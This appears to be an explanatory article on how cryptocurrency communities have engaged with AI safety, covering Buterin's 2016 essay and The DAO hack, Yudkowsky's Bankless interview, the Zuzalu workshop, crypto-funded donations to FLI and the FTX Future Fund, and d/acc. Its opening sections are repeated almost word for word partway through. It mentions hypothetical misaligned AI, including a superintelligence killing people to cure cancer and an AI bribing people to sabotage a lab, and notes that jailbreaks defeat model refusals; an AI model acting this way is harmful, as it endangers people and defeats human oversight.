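# How cryptocurrency and decentralisation communities have engaged with AI safety

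## What the two communities are and how they met

People who build cryptocurrencies and people who work on AI safety have been in contact since the 2010s. They have exchanged ideas, and most of the money between them has gone from cryptocurrency fortunes to safety research. The two groups grew partly out of the same circle of 1990s futurists, but they often disagree about where the danger from AI lies and who should have the power to act on it.

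### Blockchains, tokens and DAOs

A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, which follow shared rules to decide which entries to add, so no single participant can rewrite the record. A token is a tradable unit on the ledger that people use to pay participants or to vote. Bitcoin, the best-known blockchain, mainly handles payments. Ethereum, which the programmer Vitalik Buterin described in a 2013 white paper, also runs programs.

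Those programs are smart contracts, which sit on the blockchain and move funds or enforce rules without an operator. Nick Szabo, who coined the term in the 1990s, had a vending machine in mind, according to *Smart contracts* (De Filippi, Wray and Sileno, 2021). The buyer puts in coins, the machine releases the goods, and neither party needs to trust the other. Ethereum's *Introduction to smart contracts* says that nobody can change a contract's code once it exists. Agoric's *Smart Contracts* quotes Buterin's early definition of one as "essentially an automated agent" with its own address and balance. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that keeps its funds and rules in smart contracts and makes decisions by member vote.

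Most of this community distrusts single points of control. A bank can freeze an account and a company can change its terms, and blockchain developers would rather nobody had that power. In practice, somebody usually has a little of it. De Filippi and colleagues point out that the people who run a network can jointly block or rewrite a contract, and that a contract which depends on outside facts needs a trusted party to supply them. Not everyone close to the movement wants software in charge, either. In *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, Giulio Prisco has reservations about DAOs because he wants "people to make important decisions, not software."

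### Alignment and existential risk

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, by accident or through misuse. Their central technical problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Developers cannot write down everything they want, so they train the system on a stand-in such as human approval, and the system may find unintended ways to score well.

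Many in AI safety worry most about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. A misaligned superintelligence might cause human extinction or another catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, a danger known as an existential risk. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest organisation devoted to this risk. He also started LessWrong, the online forum where much of the argument has taken place. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun reply that superintelligent machines would have no built-in desire for self-preservation.

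### Early contacts

In the 1990s, some of the future leaders of both communities were on the Extropians' mailing list. The Extropians were libertarian technological optimists who discussed life extension, digital money and machine intelligence. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* lists Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the notable members, along with Szabo, Wei Dai and Hal Finney. Finney later received the first Bitcoin transaction, and *A double feature on the Extropians* names him, Dai and Szabo as the three likely candidates to be Bitcoin's anonymous inventor. Szabo published his 1996 article on smart contracts in the group's magazine, *Extropy*.

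Contact between the two communities had declined by 31 December 2014, when Buterin wrote that cryptocurrency developers should "reach out to LessWrong more", because they were missing useful work in game theory and computer science. The LessWrong thread *Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin mentions LessWrong, discusses the various camps and ideologies* drew mixed replies. One reader was pleased to see the forum get some credit, and another asked how people there would benefit, given that academics already studied cryptocurrencies. Most of the thread was a dispute over whether a blockchain can be secure without Bitcoin's heavy use of electricity, and AI hardly came up.

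### Buterin's 2016 essay

Buterin made the connection to AI on 4 July 2016, in his essay *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*. ("Cryptoeconomics" is the design of incentives for blockchain systems, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk.) Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who had proposed research into blockchains as a tool for global coordination, commented on a draft. Buterin later reprinted the essay in *Proof of Stake*, a book of his essays.

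He wrote it during an emergency. That spring, a project called The DAO had raised over $150 million on Ethereum for a collectively managed investment fund. In *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again*, Emin Gün Sirer (2026) recounts that he and two colleagues published a warning about its design in May 2016, about three weeks before an attacker drained roughly $60 million. Sirer compares the bug to a cash machine that checks the balance, pays out, and only then deducts the money. The attacker kept withdrawing before the deduction happened. The contract followed its code, but its developers had not intended the code to allow this.

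Buterin saw the same gap in AI. A superintelligent system asked to cure cancer may work out that killing everyone is the most reliable method, and if it is forbidden to kill, it may freeze everyone instead. In both fields, he argued, people were trying to regulate a very smart system with unpredictable behaviour using a "very simple and dumb system" that they could not easily alter afterwards. As a rough comparison, he described AI safety as agents with an IQ of 150 controlling agents with an IQ of 6,000, and cryptoeconomics as agents with an IQ of 5 controlling agents with an IQ of 150.

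He thought blockchain developers had some partial remedies to offer:

- **Deliberate delay.** The DAO's rules imposed a long wait on every action, so the stolen money was still stuck when he wrote, and the community had time to plan a rescue.
- **Curators with limited powers.** Some developers wanted a few people who could rescue a DAO under attack but could not do more than moderate damage if they turned on it. Buterin likened this to research on AI systems that people can safely interrupt.
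- **Formal verification.** A computer can prove that a program has a stated property, for instance that a certain action cannot happen in less than seven days. No such proof can establish that a system is "honest" in general, but in AI it might catch simple bugs in a reward function.
- **Redundant teams.** Several groups build the same component independently, so that one group's oversight does not pass through the whole system. Buterin called decentralisation of this kind the biggest lesson of all.

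He also recommended that the cryptocurrency community draw on AI safety theorists' work on cooperation between agents that can read each other's source code. Two such agents can each commit to pursuing the average of their goals, and he thought a DAO could make that kind of commitment in practice.

Delay is the remedy with the best evidence behind it, and it holds up thieves as well as honest members. Members who wanted to leave The DAO had to create a "child DAO" and go through waiting periods and votes before they could withdraw their funds, which Sirer had criticised as the first red flag.

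On 20 July 2016 the Ethereum community returned the money through a hard fork, a change to the network's rules. Some users rejected the fork. Fortune (2016) reported their complaint that influential investors in The DAO, who stood to gain, were lobbying for it. The objectors kept using the old ledger as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still held around $7 million worth of tokens that September.

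The fork and an exchange under the essay on LessWrong, where Emerson Spartz reposted it five years later, both show the weak point of the analogy. One reader did not see why AI safety had to involve an inflexible controller, since nothing forces people to give an AI a fixed objective. Another answered that in the AI case the simple, dumb system is humanity, compared with a superintelligence. Buterin's IQ figures support the second reading, and on that reading the two cases differ in the most important respect. When The DAO's code failed, thousands of people who were smarter than the code and about as smart as the thief overruled it, but if humans are the dumb controller, there is nobody to step in when they fail.

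The remedies weaken in the same way. A delay helps if the other side has to wait too, as The DAO's attacker did. Redundant teams protect against independent mistakes, but they help little if no team knows how to align the system. I would put formal verification somewhere in between, because a person writes a smart contract's code and can specify what it should do, while a modern AI model is a large set of numbers produced by training.

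## What the two communities are and how they met

People who build cryptocurrencies and people who work on AI safety have been in contact since the 2010s. Most of the money that has passed between them has gone from cryptocurrency fortunes to safety research, and each group has taken ideas from the other. The two groups grew partly out of the same circle of 1990s futurists, but they often disagree about where the danger from AI lies and who should have the power to act on it.

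### Blockchains, tokens and DAOs

A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, which use shared rules to decide which entries come next, so no single participant can rewrite the record. A token is a tradable unit on a blockchain that people use to pay participants or to vote. Bitcoin, the best-known blockchain, mainly handles payments. Ethereum, which the programmer Vitalik Buterin described in a 2013 white paper, also runs programs.

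Those programs are smart contracts, which sit on the blockchain and move funds or enforce rules without an operator. Nick Szabo coined the term in the 1990s with a vending machine in mind (De Filippi, Wray and Sileno, 2021, *Smart contracts*). The buyer puts in coins, the machine releases the goods, and neither party needs to trust the other. According to Ethereum's *Introduction to smart contracts*, nobody can change a contract's code once it exists. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that keeps its funds and rules in smart contracts and decides by member votes.

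Most of this community distrusts single points of control. A bank can freeze an account and a company can change its terms, and blockchain developers would rather nobody had that power. In practice, somebody usually has a little of it. De Filippi and colleagues point out that the people who run a network can jointly block or rewrite a contract, and that a contract which depends on outside facts needs a trusted party to supply them. Not everyone close to the movement wants software in charge, either. In *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, Giulio Prisco has reservations about DAOs because, he writes, "I want people to make important decisions, not software."

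### Alignment and existential risk

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident or through misuse. Their central technical problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Developers cannot write down everything they want, so they train the system on a stand-in such as human approval, and it may learn to score well in ways nobody intended.

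Many in the field worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every area. A misaligned superintelligence might cause human extinction or another catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, a danger known as an existential risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has been warning about it for two decades. He also started LessWrong, an online forum where much of the argument has taken place. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun reply that superintelligent machines would have no built-in desire for self-preservation.

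### Early contacts

In the 1990s several future leaders of both communities were on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of libertarian technological optimists interested in life extension and machine intelligence. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the notable members, along with Szabo, Wei Dai and Hal Finney. Finney later received the first Bitcoin transaction, and *A double feature on the Extropians* names him, Dai and Szabo as the three likely candidates to be Bitcoin's anonymous inventor. Szabo published his 1996 article on smart contracts in the group's magazine, *Extropy*.

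On 31 December 2014, Buterin wrote that cryptocurrency developers should "reach out to LessWrong more" so as not to miss useful work in game theory and computer science. In the LessWrong thread about his remarks, *Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin mentions LessWrong, discusses the various camps and ideologies*, one reader was pleased to see the site get some credit. Another asked what its members would gain, given that academics already studied cryptocurrencies. Most of the thread was a dispute over whether a blockchain can be secure without Bitcoin's heavy use of electricity.

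### Buterin's 2016 essay

Buterin made the connection to AI on 4 July 2016 in an essay titled *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*. (Cryptoeconomics is the design of incentives for blockchain systems; "x-risk" is short for existential risk.) Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who had proposed research into blockchains as a tool for global coordination, commented on a draft. Buterin later reprinted the essay in *Proof of Stake*, a book of his essays.

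He wrote it during the crisis over The DAO, a collectively managed investment fund that had raised over $150 million on Ethereum that spring. In *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again*, Emin Gün Sirer (2026) recounts that he and two colleagues published a warning about its design in May 2016, three weeks before an attacker drained roughly $60 million. Sirer compares the bug to a cash machine that checks the balance, pays out, and only then deducts the money, which let the attacker keep withdrawing before the deduction happened. The contract ran as its code was written, which was not what its developers had intended.

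Buterin saw the same gap in AI. A superintelligent system asked to cure cancer may work out that killing everyone is the most reliable method, and if it is forbidden to kill, it may freeze everyone instead. He argued that people in both fields were trying to regulate a very smart, unpredictable system with a "very simple and dumb system" that they could not easily change afterwards. He roughly described AI safety as agents with an IQ of 150 controlling agents with an IQ of 6,000, and cryptoeconomics as agents with an IQ of 5 controlling agents with an IQ of 150.

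Buterin thought blockchain developers had some partial remedies to offer. One was deliberate delay: the DAO's rules imposed a long wait on every action, so the thief still couldn't withdraw the stolen money when he wrote, and the community had time to plan a rescue. Some developers also wanted curators, a few people with enough power to save a DAO under attack but not enough to do more than moderate damage if they attacked it themselves. Buterin likened this to research on AI systems that people can safely interrupt.

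He also pointed to formal verification, in which a computer proves that a program has a stated property, such as that a certain action cannot happen in less than seven days. He conceded that no such proof can establish that a system is "honest" in general, but said formal verification might catch simple bugs in an AI's reward function. He thought the biggest lesson was decentralisation itself, with different teams building the same component independently so that one team's oversight does not affect the whole system.

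He also recommended that the cryptocurrency community borrow from AI safety theorists' work on cooperation between agents that can read each other's source code. Two such agents can each commit to pursuing the average of their goals, and he thought DAOs could make such commitments in practice.

Delay is the remedy with the best evidence behind it, though Sirer took it as his first red flag about The DAO. Members who wanted to leave had to create a "child DAO" and go through waiting periods and votes before they could withdraw their funds. These requirements also keep a thief from withdrawing funds quickly.

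On 20 July 2016 the Ethereum community returned the money through a hard fork, a change to the network's rules. Some users rejected the fork. Fortune (2016) reported their complaint that influential investors in The DAO, who stood to gain, were lobbying for it. The objectors kept using the old ledger as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still held around $7 million worth of tokens that September.

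The fork exposes a weakness in the analogy, as does a discussion on LessWrong, where Emerson Spartz reposted the essay five years later. One reader did not see why AI safety had to involve an inflexible controller, since nothing forces people to give an AI a fixed objective. Another replied that humanity is the simple, dumb system when compared with a superintelligence. Buterin's IQ figures support the second reading, but if so, the most important difference between the two cases is that humanity has no one to step in if it fails. The DAO had a community of people who were smarter than its code and about as smart as the thief, and they overruled the code when it failed.

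The remedies weaken for the same reason. A delay helps only if the other side has to wait too, as The DAO's attacker did. Redundant teams protect against independent mistakes, but they help little if no team knows how to align the system. Formal verification needs a precise statement of what the program should do, and the cancer example illustrates how hard that is to write. The remedies are still useful against ordinary bugs, and against AI systems not much more capable than the people overseeing them.

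Other commenters discussed what cryptocurrency does for an AI in practice. One worried that it lets AIs take part in the economy without human intermediaries. A second replied that any programming interface would do the same. The counterargument was that banks demand identity documents and deliberately block bots, whereas a clever enough script with a crypto wallet could earn money and hire people without using a bank. The commenter who argued this still doubted that it changed existential risk much, because a self-improving AI could probably hijack the banks too. Another reader valued blockchain experiments with voting and funding public goods, since AI risk is partly a coordination problem. Spartz offered $100 for any forum post that applied crypto ideas to existential risk and received 25 upvotes.

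### Yudkowsky on Bankless

A much larger cryptocurrency audience heard the AI safety argument in February 2023, when Yudkowsky appeared on the podcast Bankless. The hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, had planned to start with ChatGPT and finish on crypto. After Yudkowsky told them he expected a superintelligence to kill everyone, they dropped the crypto discussion because it felt pointless.

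He argued that developers can train a system to behave in a certain way but cannot choose the goals it ends up with. Natural selection shaped humans only for reproduction, yet humans use condoms. A superintelligence whose goals left people out would use the atoms in their bodies for something else. Nobody would survive, so researchers could not learn from the failure.

Buterin had predicted that later projects would learn heavily from The DAO, and they did. Sirer describes how audits became standard practice after 2016 and companies formed to check smart contracts. Yudkowsky agreed that security fields learn this way, "by having the disaster happen", but denied that AI developers would get a second attempt.

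Yudkowsky did ask for help from people with what he called a security mindset, who look for the ways a system will fail before anyone attacks it. An ordinary designer puts a password on a system, and a better one encrypts the password file. Someone with a security mindset assumes the file will leak anyway and stores only scrambled versions of the passwords. Yudkowsky said that people in "crypto" were good at breaking things and that some of them might try breaking AI systems. Listeners later disagreed about whether he meant cryptocurrency or cryptography. He went on to say that anyone can design a code but experts prove themselves by breaking them, which suggests he meant cryptography. He advised successful cryptocurrency people against starting their own research outfits, which he thought would produce fake research without that mindset.

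He also attacked openness, a value that many of his listeners held. He thought publishing AI technology for everyone to build on would lead to the same disaster faster, although he did not think secrecy would prevent it either. In Bankless' later *We're Not Going to Die*, the economist Robin Hanson, another former Extropian, argued that Yudkowsky was wrong.

### The Zuzalu workshop

On 7 May 2023 the two communities met for a day at Zuzalu, a temporary settlement in Montenegro that Buterin had initiated. The organisers opened the programme, *From Asimov's Laws to Ethereum's Protocol* (2023), with the central question of his 2016 essay. Buterin described AI dystopias and utopias, Jessica Taylor surveyed alignment research since 2008, and Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, spoke about his year working on safety at OpenAI. Nate Soares of MIRI and Rob Knight discussed whether one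 can treat alignment as a separate layer, like those in a computer network, and leave ethics to another layer.

Deger Turan presented the Open Agency Architecture, the plan closest to Buterin's hopes for formal verification. The researcher David Dalrymple had proposed it in 2022, and Turan and his colleagues planned to develop it, starting with small applications in particular fields. Developers would build a formal model of the world and use it to constrain a powerful trained system, rather than deploy the system directly, so that it produced weaker outputs whose alignment people could verify. According to the abstract, this would require a "massive and wide ranging" modelling effort, so the plan still needs a great deal of work.

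The blockchain researchers mostly offered their own field as a test case. Phil Daian, who had published a detailed analysis of the attack on The DAO as a doctoral student, talked about maximal extractable value (MEV), the profit available to whoever can choose the order of transactions on a blockchain. Daian saw the bots that constantly compete for MEV as unaligned machines whose separate incentives push them to a common outcome, which made them a harsh, realistic test for theories about artificial agents. He concluded that privacy and decentralisation were the key to an aligned future. Xinyuan Sun was more guarded. Smart contracts let agents bind themselves to future actions, which might help humans and AIs cooperate, but Sun argued that the harmful side effects of such commitments are the same problem as a large part of alignment.

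Barry Whitehat proposed a way to stop an AI from bribing people to betray humanity. Cryptographers can design a vote so that nobody can prove how they voted, which means a briber cannot check whether people voted as they were paid to. Whitehat suggested combining this with proof that each participant is a distinct human. The proposal should work when the bribed act is a vote or a signature. But in the scenario Yudkowsky had described on Bankless, an AI pays someone to mix the contents of packages from a laboratory, and the AI can tell from the result whether the person did it.

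Most of the day's proposals were sketches, but Saffron Huang presented data from five studies in which 2,508 participants chose principles for an AI assistant. Participants who did not know their own position in the group more often wanted the assistant to put the worst-off first. Daniel Kang described using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to audit AI systems such as Twitter's recommendation algorithm.

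### Opposed views within crypto

People in the crypto community hold several opposed views on AI. Buterin advocates defensive acceleration (d/acc), which means speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. He has discussed it at length with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Builders of decentralised AI see the main danger in a few companies or governments controlling the strongest models, and want to spread models and training widely. Effective accelerationists (e/acc), who have allies among cryptocurrency investors, want technology, and AI above all, to advance as fast as possible. Other cryptocurrency holders share Yudkowsky's fear of losing control of AI and have given money to prevent it.

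Professional background doesn't reliably predict people's views. In one discussion that included several Zuzalu speakers, a veteran AI safety researcher was happy for developers to release models openly without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. A participant who had joined out of concern about centralisation objected, and thought that open models accounted for most of the misuse.

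## Cryptocurrency fortunes as a source of AI safety money

In 2021 Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) tokens with a nominal value of about $665 million, probably the largest gift from cryptocurrency wealth to a group working on AI safety. FLI is a nonprofit that Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others set up in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Its income in 2020 was $482,479, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*.

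### The Shiba Inu gift

Buterin had not bought the tokens or asked for them. In August 2020 someone using the name Ryoshi created Shiba Inu, a "meme coin" whose value rested mostly on jokes and attention, and claimed to have given him half the supply. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021) reported in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* that Ryoshi reasoned the coin would "grow and survive" as long as Buterin did not sell. Buterin said the creators gave him the coins so they could advertise his ownership. By the spring of 2021 his holding was worth over $1 billion on paper.

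Buterin expected the bubble to burst and hurried to sell. Malwa (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI…*, retells how Buterin phoned his stepmother in Canada and asked her to read out a 78-digit number from a piece of paper in his closet, which he needed to add to another number in his backpack. He sold what he could and gave $50 million to GiveWell, a charity evaluator. He split the remaining tokens between FLI and CryptoRelief, a COVID-19 relief fund for India. *How Effective Altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate* gives some of the credit to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good.

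The nominal value was the number of tokens multiplied by the market price, and nobody could sell that many at that price. The coin fell 33% after the India gift became public. Buterin expected FLI to raise $10–25 million, but he later put the figure at roughly $500 million.

FLI's 2021 tax return, reproduced in Intellispect's *Future Of Life Institute*, supports Buterin's account. It shows $665.9 million in non-cash gifts and a $123.6 million loss on asset sales. If the whole loss came from selling the tokens, they raised about $542 million, at least 20 times what he had expected.

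### Where the money went

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held $537.1 million at the end of 2021 and $11.6 million a year later. Its *Statements of Financial Position* record a $150.8 million investment loss in 2022 and $372.7 million in grants, so the drop did not come from spending on AI safety research. The largest known grants went to organisations that FLI had created itself.

| Year | Contributions received | Grants made | Total expenses | Net assets at year end |
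|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $670.5m | $13.5m | $16.1m | $537.1m |
| 2022 | $0.02m | $372.7m | $379.0m | $11.6m |
| 2023 | $4.9m | $9.2m | $16.3m | $1.2m |
| 2024 | $21.1m | $7.3m | $17.4m | $5.1m |
| 2025 | $45.2m | $26.7m | $46.2m | $4.3m |

One was the Lightcone Foundation, a grantmaker unrelated to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* lists a $162.6 million grant to establish the foundation. The foundation's tax return for 2022, reproduced by Siviq, names four directors, all of whom also sat on FLI's board: Tegmark, Tallinn, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Another $25.0 million went to the Future of Life Foundation, which starts new organisations. Cause IQ shows that it received the money in 2022. These two transfers make up about half of FLI's grants that year.

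Lightcone has since been passing the money back to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). According to FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025, Lightcone gave FLI $45.2 million that year, and one donor supplied 99% of FLI's revenue. FLI's small balance in the table is misleading because a related foundation holds much of the money and passes it on as FLI needs it. FLI says the gift created its endowment.

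The gift has paid for research, policy work and publicity. The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) introduces the first Vitalik Buterin Fellows in AI Existential Safety (eight doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher) and lists $1 million for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and $450,000 for an AI policy programme at Berkeley. In 2024 the institute gave $1.5 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and $365,000 for collaboration with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

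FLI spent some of the money on causes unrelated to AI, including over $1.1 million on Wise Ancestors, a biodiversity conservation project, and about $620,000 on one 2024 grant for research into the consequences of nuclear war. The $500 million is therefore an upper limit on what the gift could add to AI safety. FLI and its related foundations have also kept a large part of it for later years.

### Buterin's break with FLI

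On 13 March 2026 Buterin publicly distanced himself from FLI's political work. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* quotes him as saying he wrote because people often mentioned the donation and connected him to FLI's policy actions. He said that in 2021 FLI had shown him a plan covering all the major existential risks, along with work on peace and on helping people find out what is true. He said FLI had since turned to cultural and political campaigns as its main method.

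Buterin says FLI justified the change by arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can, was fast approaching. He says FLI believed it had to act aggressively to counter the lobbying budgets of large AI companies.

FLI's spending on marketing and communications rose from $0.96 million in 2023 to $1.86 million in 2024 and $5.8 million in 2025. The 2024 return on Siviq also shows $1.1 million paid to a communications firm and $439,000 to the law firm Dentons for strategic and lobbying consulting.

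But FLI was already doing political work when Buterin made the gift, having been active in AI policy since 2017. In August 2021 it sent the European Commission recommendations on general-purpose AI, and that year it also paid another nonprofit, The Future Society, $120,000 for advocacy on the EU's AI Act. FLI's 2022 annual report lists its role in getting general-purpose systems into the Act as one of its main achievements. Buterin's complaint makes more sense as an objection to how much FLI now relies on politics.

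One of his three main objections was to well-funded political campaigns, which he thought could provoke a backlash and end in solutions that were "both authoritarian and fragile". CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* quotes his warning that such approaches "make the rest of the world your enemy."

Buterin also objected to building safeguards into AI models and biosynthesis devices, which make biological material such as DNA, so that they refuse dangerous requests. He called this approach "very fragile". Users can get around a model's refusals with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, or remove them with further training. He feared that people who relied on these safeguards would next want to ban open-source AI, and then to help one trusted company dominate the world.

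The technical half of this argument is strongest for models with open weights, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. A user can retrain such a model at home, but this does not affect a synthesis machine that checks orders against a list of dangerous sequences, although someone might tamper with the machine or disguise the order. The political half is more speculative. FLI wants governments to regulate AI companies as they do airlines and drug makers, and it refuses donations from those companies. Restrictions on open models might still strengthen the leading companies, even though FLI is not asking for one of them to win.

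Buterin also pointed out that governments usually exempt their own national security agencies from such rules, even though those agencies can be a source of the danger. He gave leaks from government laboratories as an example. This gap is as much a reason to narrow the exemptions as to regulate less.

FLI did not immediately answer Malwa's questions about the donation and Buterin's concerns. Despite these concerns, Buterin was "heartened" by a declaration on "pro-human AI" that FLI had supported, because it brought together conservatives, progressives and libertarians, and people from America, Europe and China. He also welcomed FLI's research on preventing AI from concentrating power.

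The Future of Life Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* describe building safe, reliable tools that help people as an alternative to racing towards superintelligence. This is close to d/acc, the programme of protective technology that Buterin prefers to political advocacy. Buterin and FLI have also both funded work on secure hardware. Buterin has committed about $40 million to secure hardware and related systems for privacy and cybersecurity, and FLI paid Mithril Security $1.45 million in 2024 for research and development on "compute security".

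### The FTX Future Fund

The other large source of crypto money disappeared within a year. Sam Bankman-Fried became a billionaire through the exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research, and he was the best-known donor in effective altruism. His foundation opened the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion, to AI safety, biosecurity and other work on humanity's long-term future. By the end of June it had committed $132 million in 262 grants and investments, and by September the total was about $160 million.

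In early November, customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which could not pay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Grantees still waiting for payment lost money they had counted on. Those already paid might have to return the money, because a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover payments made before the collapse. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on technical alignment, said it would return a $1.25 million grant. Effective Ventures, then the legal home of 80,000 Hours and several other effective altruist projects, agreed to pay the estate about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. Open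 Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, invited affected grantees to apply to it for funding.

The scandal gave critics a lasting way to connect AI safety with fraud, since the same movement had promoted both Bankman-Fried and much of the research. The damage is hard to measure because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, and public interest in AI safety then grew rapidly. The field did not shrink, but it might have grown faster without the scandal.

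FTX and FLI also show that the security of a donation depends heavily on when the donor's tokens are exchanged for ordinary money. FLI had sold most of its tokens by the time the cryptocurrency market crashed in 2022, and it could keep working even though its investments lost more than a quarter of their value. Future Fund grantees were relying on a single business staying wealthy. Researchers who took a job or hired staff because they had been promised a grant carried that risk without being able to see FTX's accounts.

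FTX's biggest payment to anyone in AI was its 2022 investment of about $500 million in Anthropic, a company with a stated focus on safety founded by former OpenAI staff. That was roughly three times what the Future Fund had committed to all its causes. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying creditors.

### Tallinn, McCaleb and MIRI's donors

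Tallinn has been a steadier donor than either Buterin or FTX. He made his first fortune from Skype and later put part of his wealth into cryptocurrency. In 2020 he made a five-year pledge tied to the price of ether, Ethereum's currency. For each year from 2021 to 2024, he promised to fund grants worth at least 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year.

The lowest price in 2023 was about $1,190, so he owed $23.8 million, and he gave $44 million. In 2024 the lowest price was $2,100, so he owed $42 million, and he gave $51 million. The formula allowed him to give less when the market fell, but he exceeded his obligation in both years. Most of the money went to work on existential risk, particularly AI safety.

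Jed McCaleb, who created the Mt. Gox bitcoin exchange and co-founded the payment networks Ripple and Stellar, was one of MIRI's larger early donors. He has also funded AI development through his Astera Institute, which has run a research programme that draws on neuroscience to build general AI. MIRI thinks nobody yet knows how to build general AI safely.

MIRI received two more large crypto gifts in May 2021, during Shiba Inu's first price surge. Buterin gave it about $4 million in ether, and an anonymous supporter gave about $15.6 million in MKR, the voting token of a blockchain lending system. These sums are small compared with what FLI received, but MIRI had a much narrower purpose, so nearly all of the money was for AI safety.

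### Did the money bring crypto ideas with it?

Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was unconditional, and FLI's *Finances* page says he has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions. FLI went on to use the money to campaign for government regulation, an approach he distrusts. He told FLI about his concerns several times before he published them, but he had given up any power to act on them.

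Little of FLI's grantmaking resembles the blockchain community's projects. In 2024 it gave $15,000 to Metagov, a group that studies how online communities govern themselves, for research on designing global institutions. It also supported the Collective Intelligence Project, co-founded by Zuzalu speaker Saffron Huang, through a $2.5 million grant shared with several other projects, including a journalism programme and research on nuclear war. None of the large gifts used the formulas that crypto communities have developed to give small donors more say over where money goes.

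Tallinn has influence at FLI because he helped to found it. An earlier version of FLI's *Finances* page calls him the one exception to its rule that donors do not influence its positions. The current version says he takes part as one of five directors, under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others. Buterin gave far more but has no vote, so influence at FLI has depended more on having a board seat than on the size of a donation.

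Ideas mostly travelled in the opposite direction, from AI safety to people with crypto wealth. Tallinn became worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky in 2009, before cryptocurrency made anyone rich. Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist before he founded FTX, and staffed the Future Fund with people from that movement. Buterin was recommending LessWrong to blockchain developers more than six years before his gift to FLI. These donors mostly paid for an agenda that already existed. When Buterin wanted to support his own ideas about safety, he funded secure hardware himself.

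## Defensive acceleration: Buterin's case for building protection first

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) set out d/acc, his programme for speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. The "acc" is short for "acceleration", and the "d" stands for "defence", "decentralisation", "democracy" and "differential".

The essay appeared on 27 November 2023, ten days after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Buterin thought OpenAI had given its board the power to do this as a well-meant check on the profit motive. In practice, five people had made a major decision based on secret information and refused to explain it. He saw the same flaw in many plans to save the world, which give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope that the group behaves well. He thanked Tallinn and Nate Soares of MIRI, among others, for comments.

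### Why defence and decentralisation go together

A defensive technology makes it easier to protect people than to attack them. "Differential" means developing such technologies faster than dangerous ones, rather than speeding everything up or slowing everything down. This part of d/acc comes from AI safety. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the scientist Michael Nielsen traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom, and Buterin calls d/acc a "re-branding" of the idea with more weight on liberal and democratic values. The other two words, "decentralised" and "democratic", come from those values. Decentralised technology works without a controller whom everyone has to trust, and democratic technology helps large groups make the decisions they still have to make together.

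Buterin links the four because he thinks the balance between attack and defence shapes politics. When attack is easy, people are safe only if somebody with a lot of power watches potential attackers and stops them. Otherwise, people fight until the strongest party rules. When defence is easy, people can mostly leave each other alone.

His main example is Switzerland, which gives much of its power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. Buterin attributes this to good political strategy, but also to the mountains, which make the country hard to invade. He makes the same argument about the highland peoples of Zomia in South-East Asia, who long stayed outside the reach of states, and contrasts both with the open Eurasian steppe. A few cases like these are weak evidence, since Denmark and the Netherlands are flat and also well governed. Remoteness can also protect local bullies,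 as Buterin acknowledges elsewhere in the essay.

The argument is more convincing on a smaller scale, where better defences remove some of the need for policing. Governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch individual hackers if computers are hard to hack, and less reason to restrict people who might spread a disease if a vaccine arrives quickly.

Buterin had also seen a dispute over penalties when he advised Gitcoin, a platform that adds matching money to small donations for public projects. In its fourth funding round, some of the top earners were Twitter influencers whom other users considered harmful. For the fifth round, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. "Lots of people hated it," he recalls. He concluded that communities find it much harder to agree on what to penalise than on what to support. Good defences reduce how often communities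 have to decide what to penalise.

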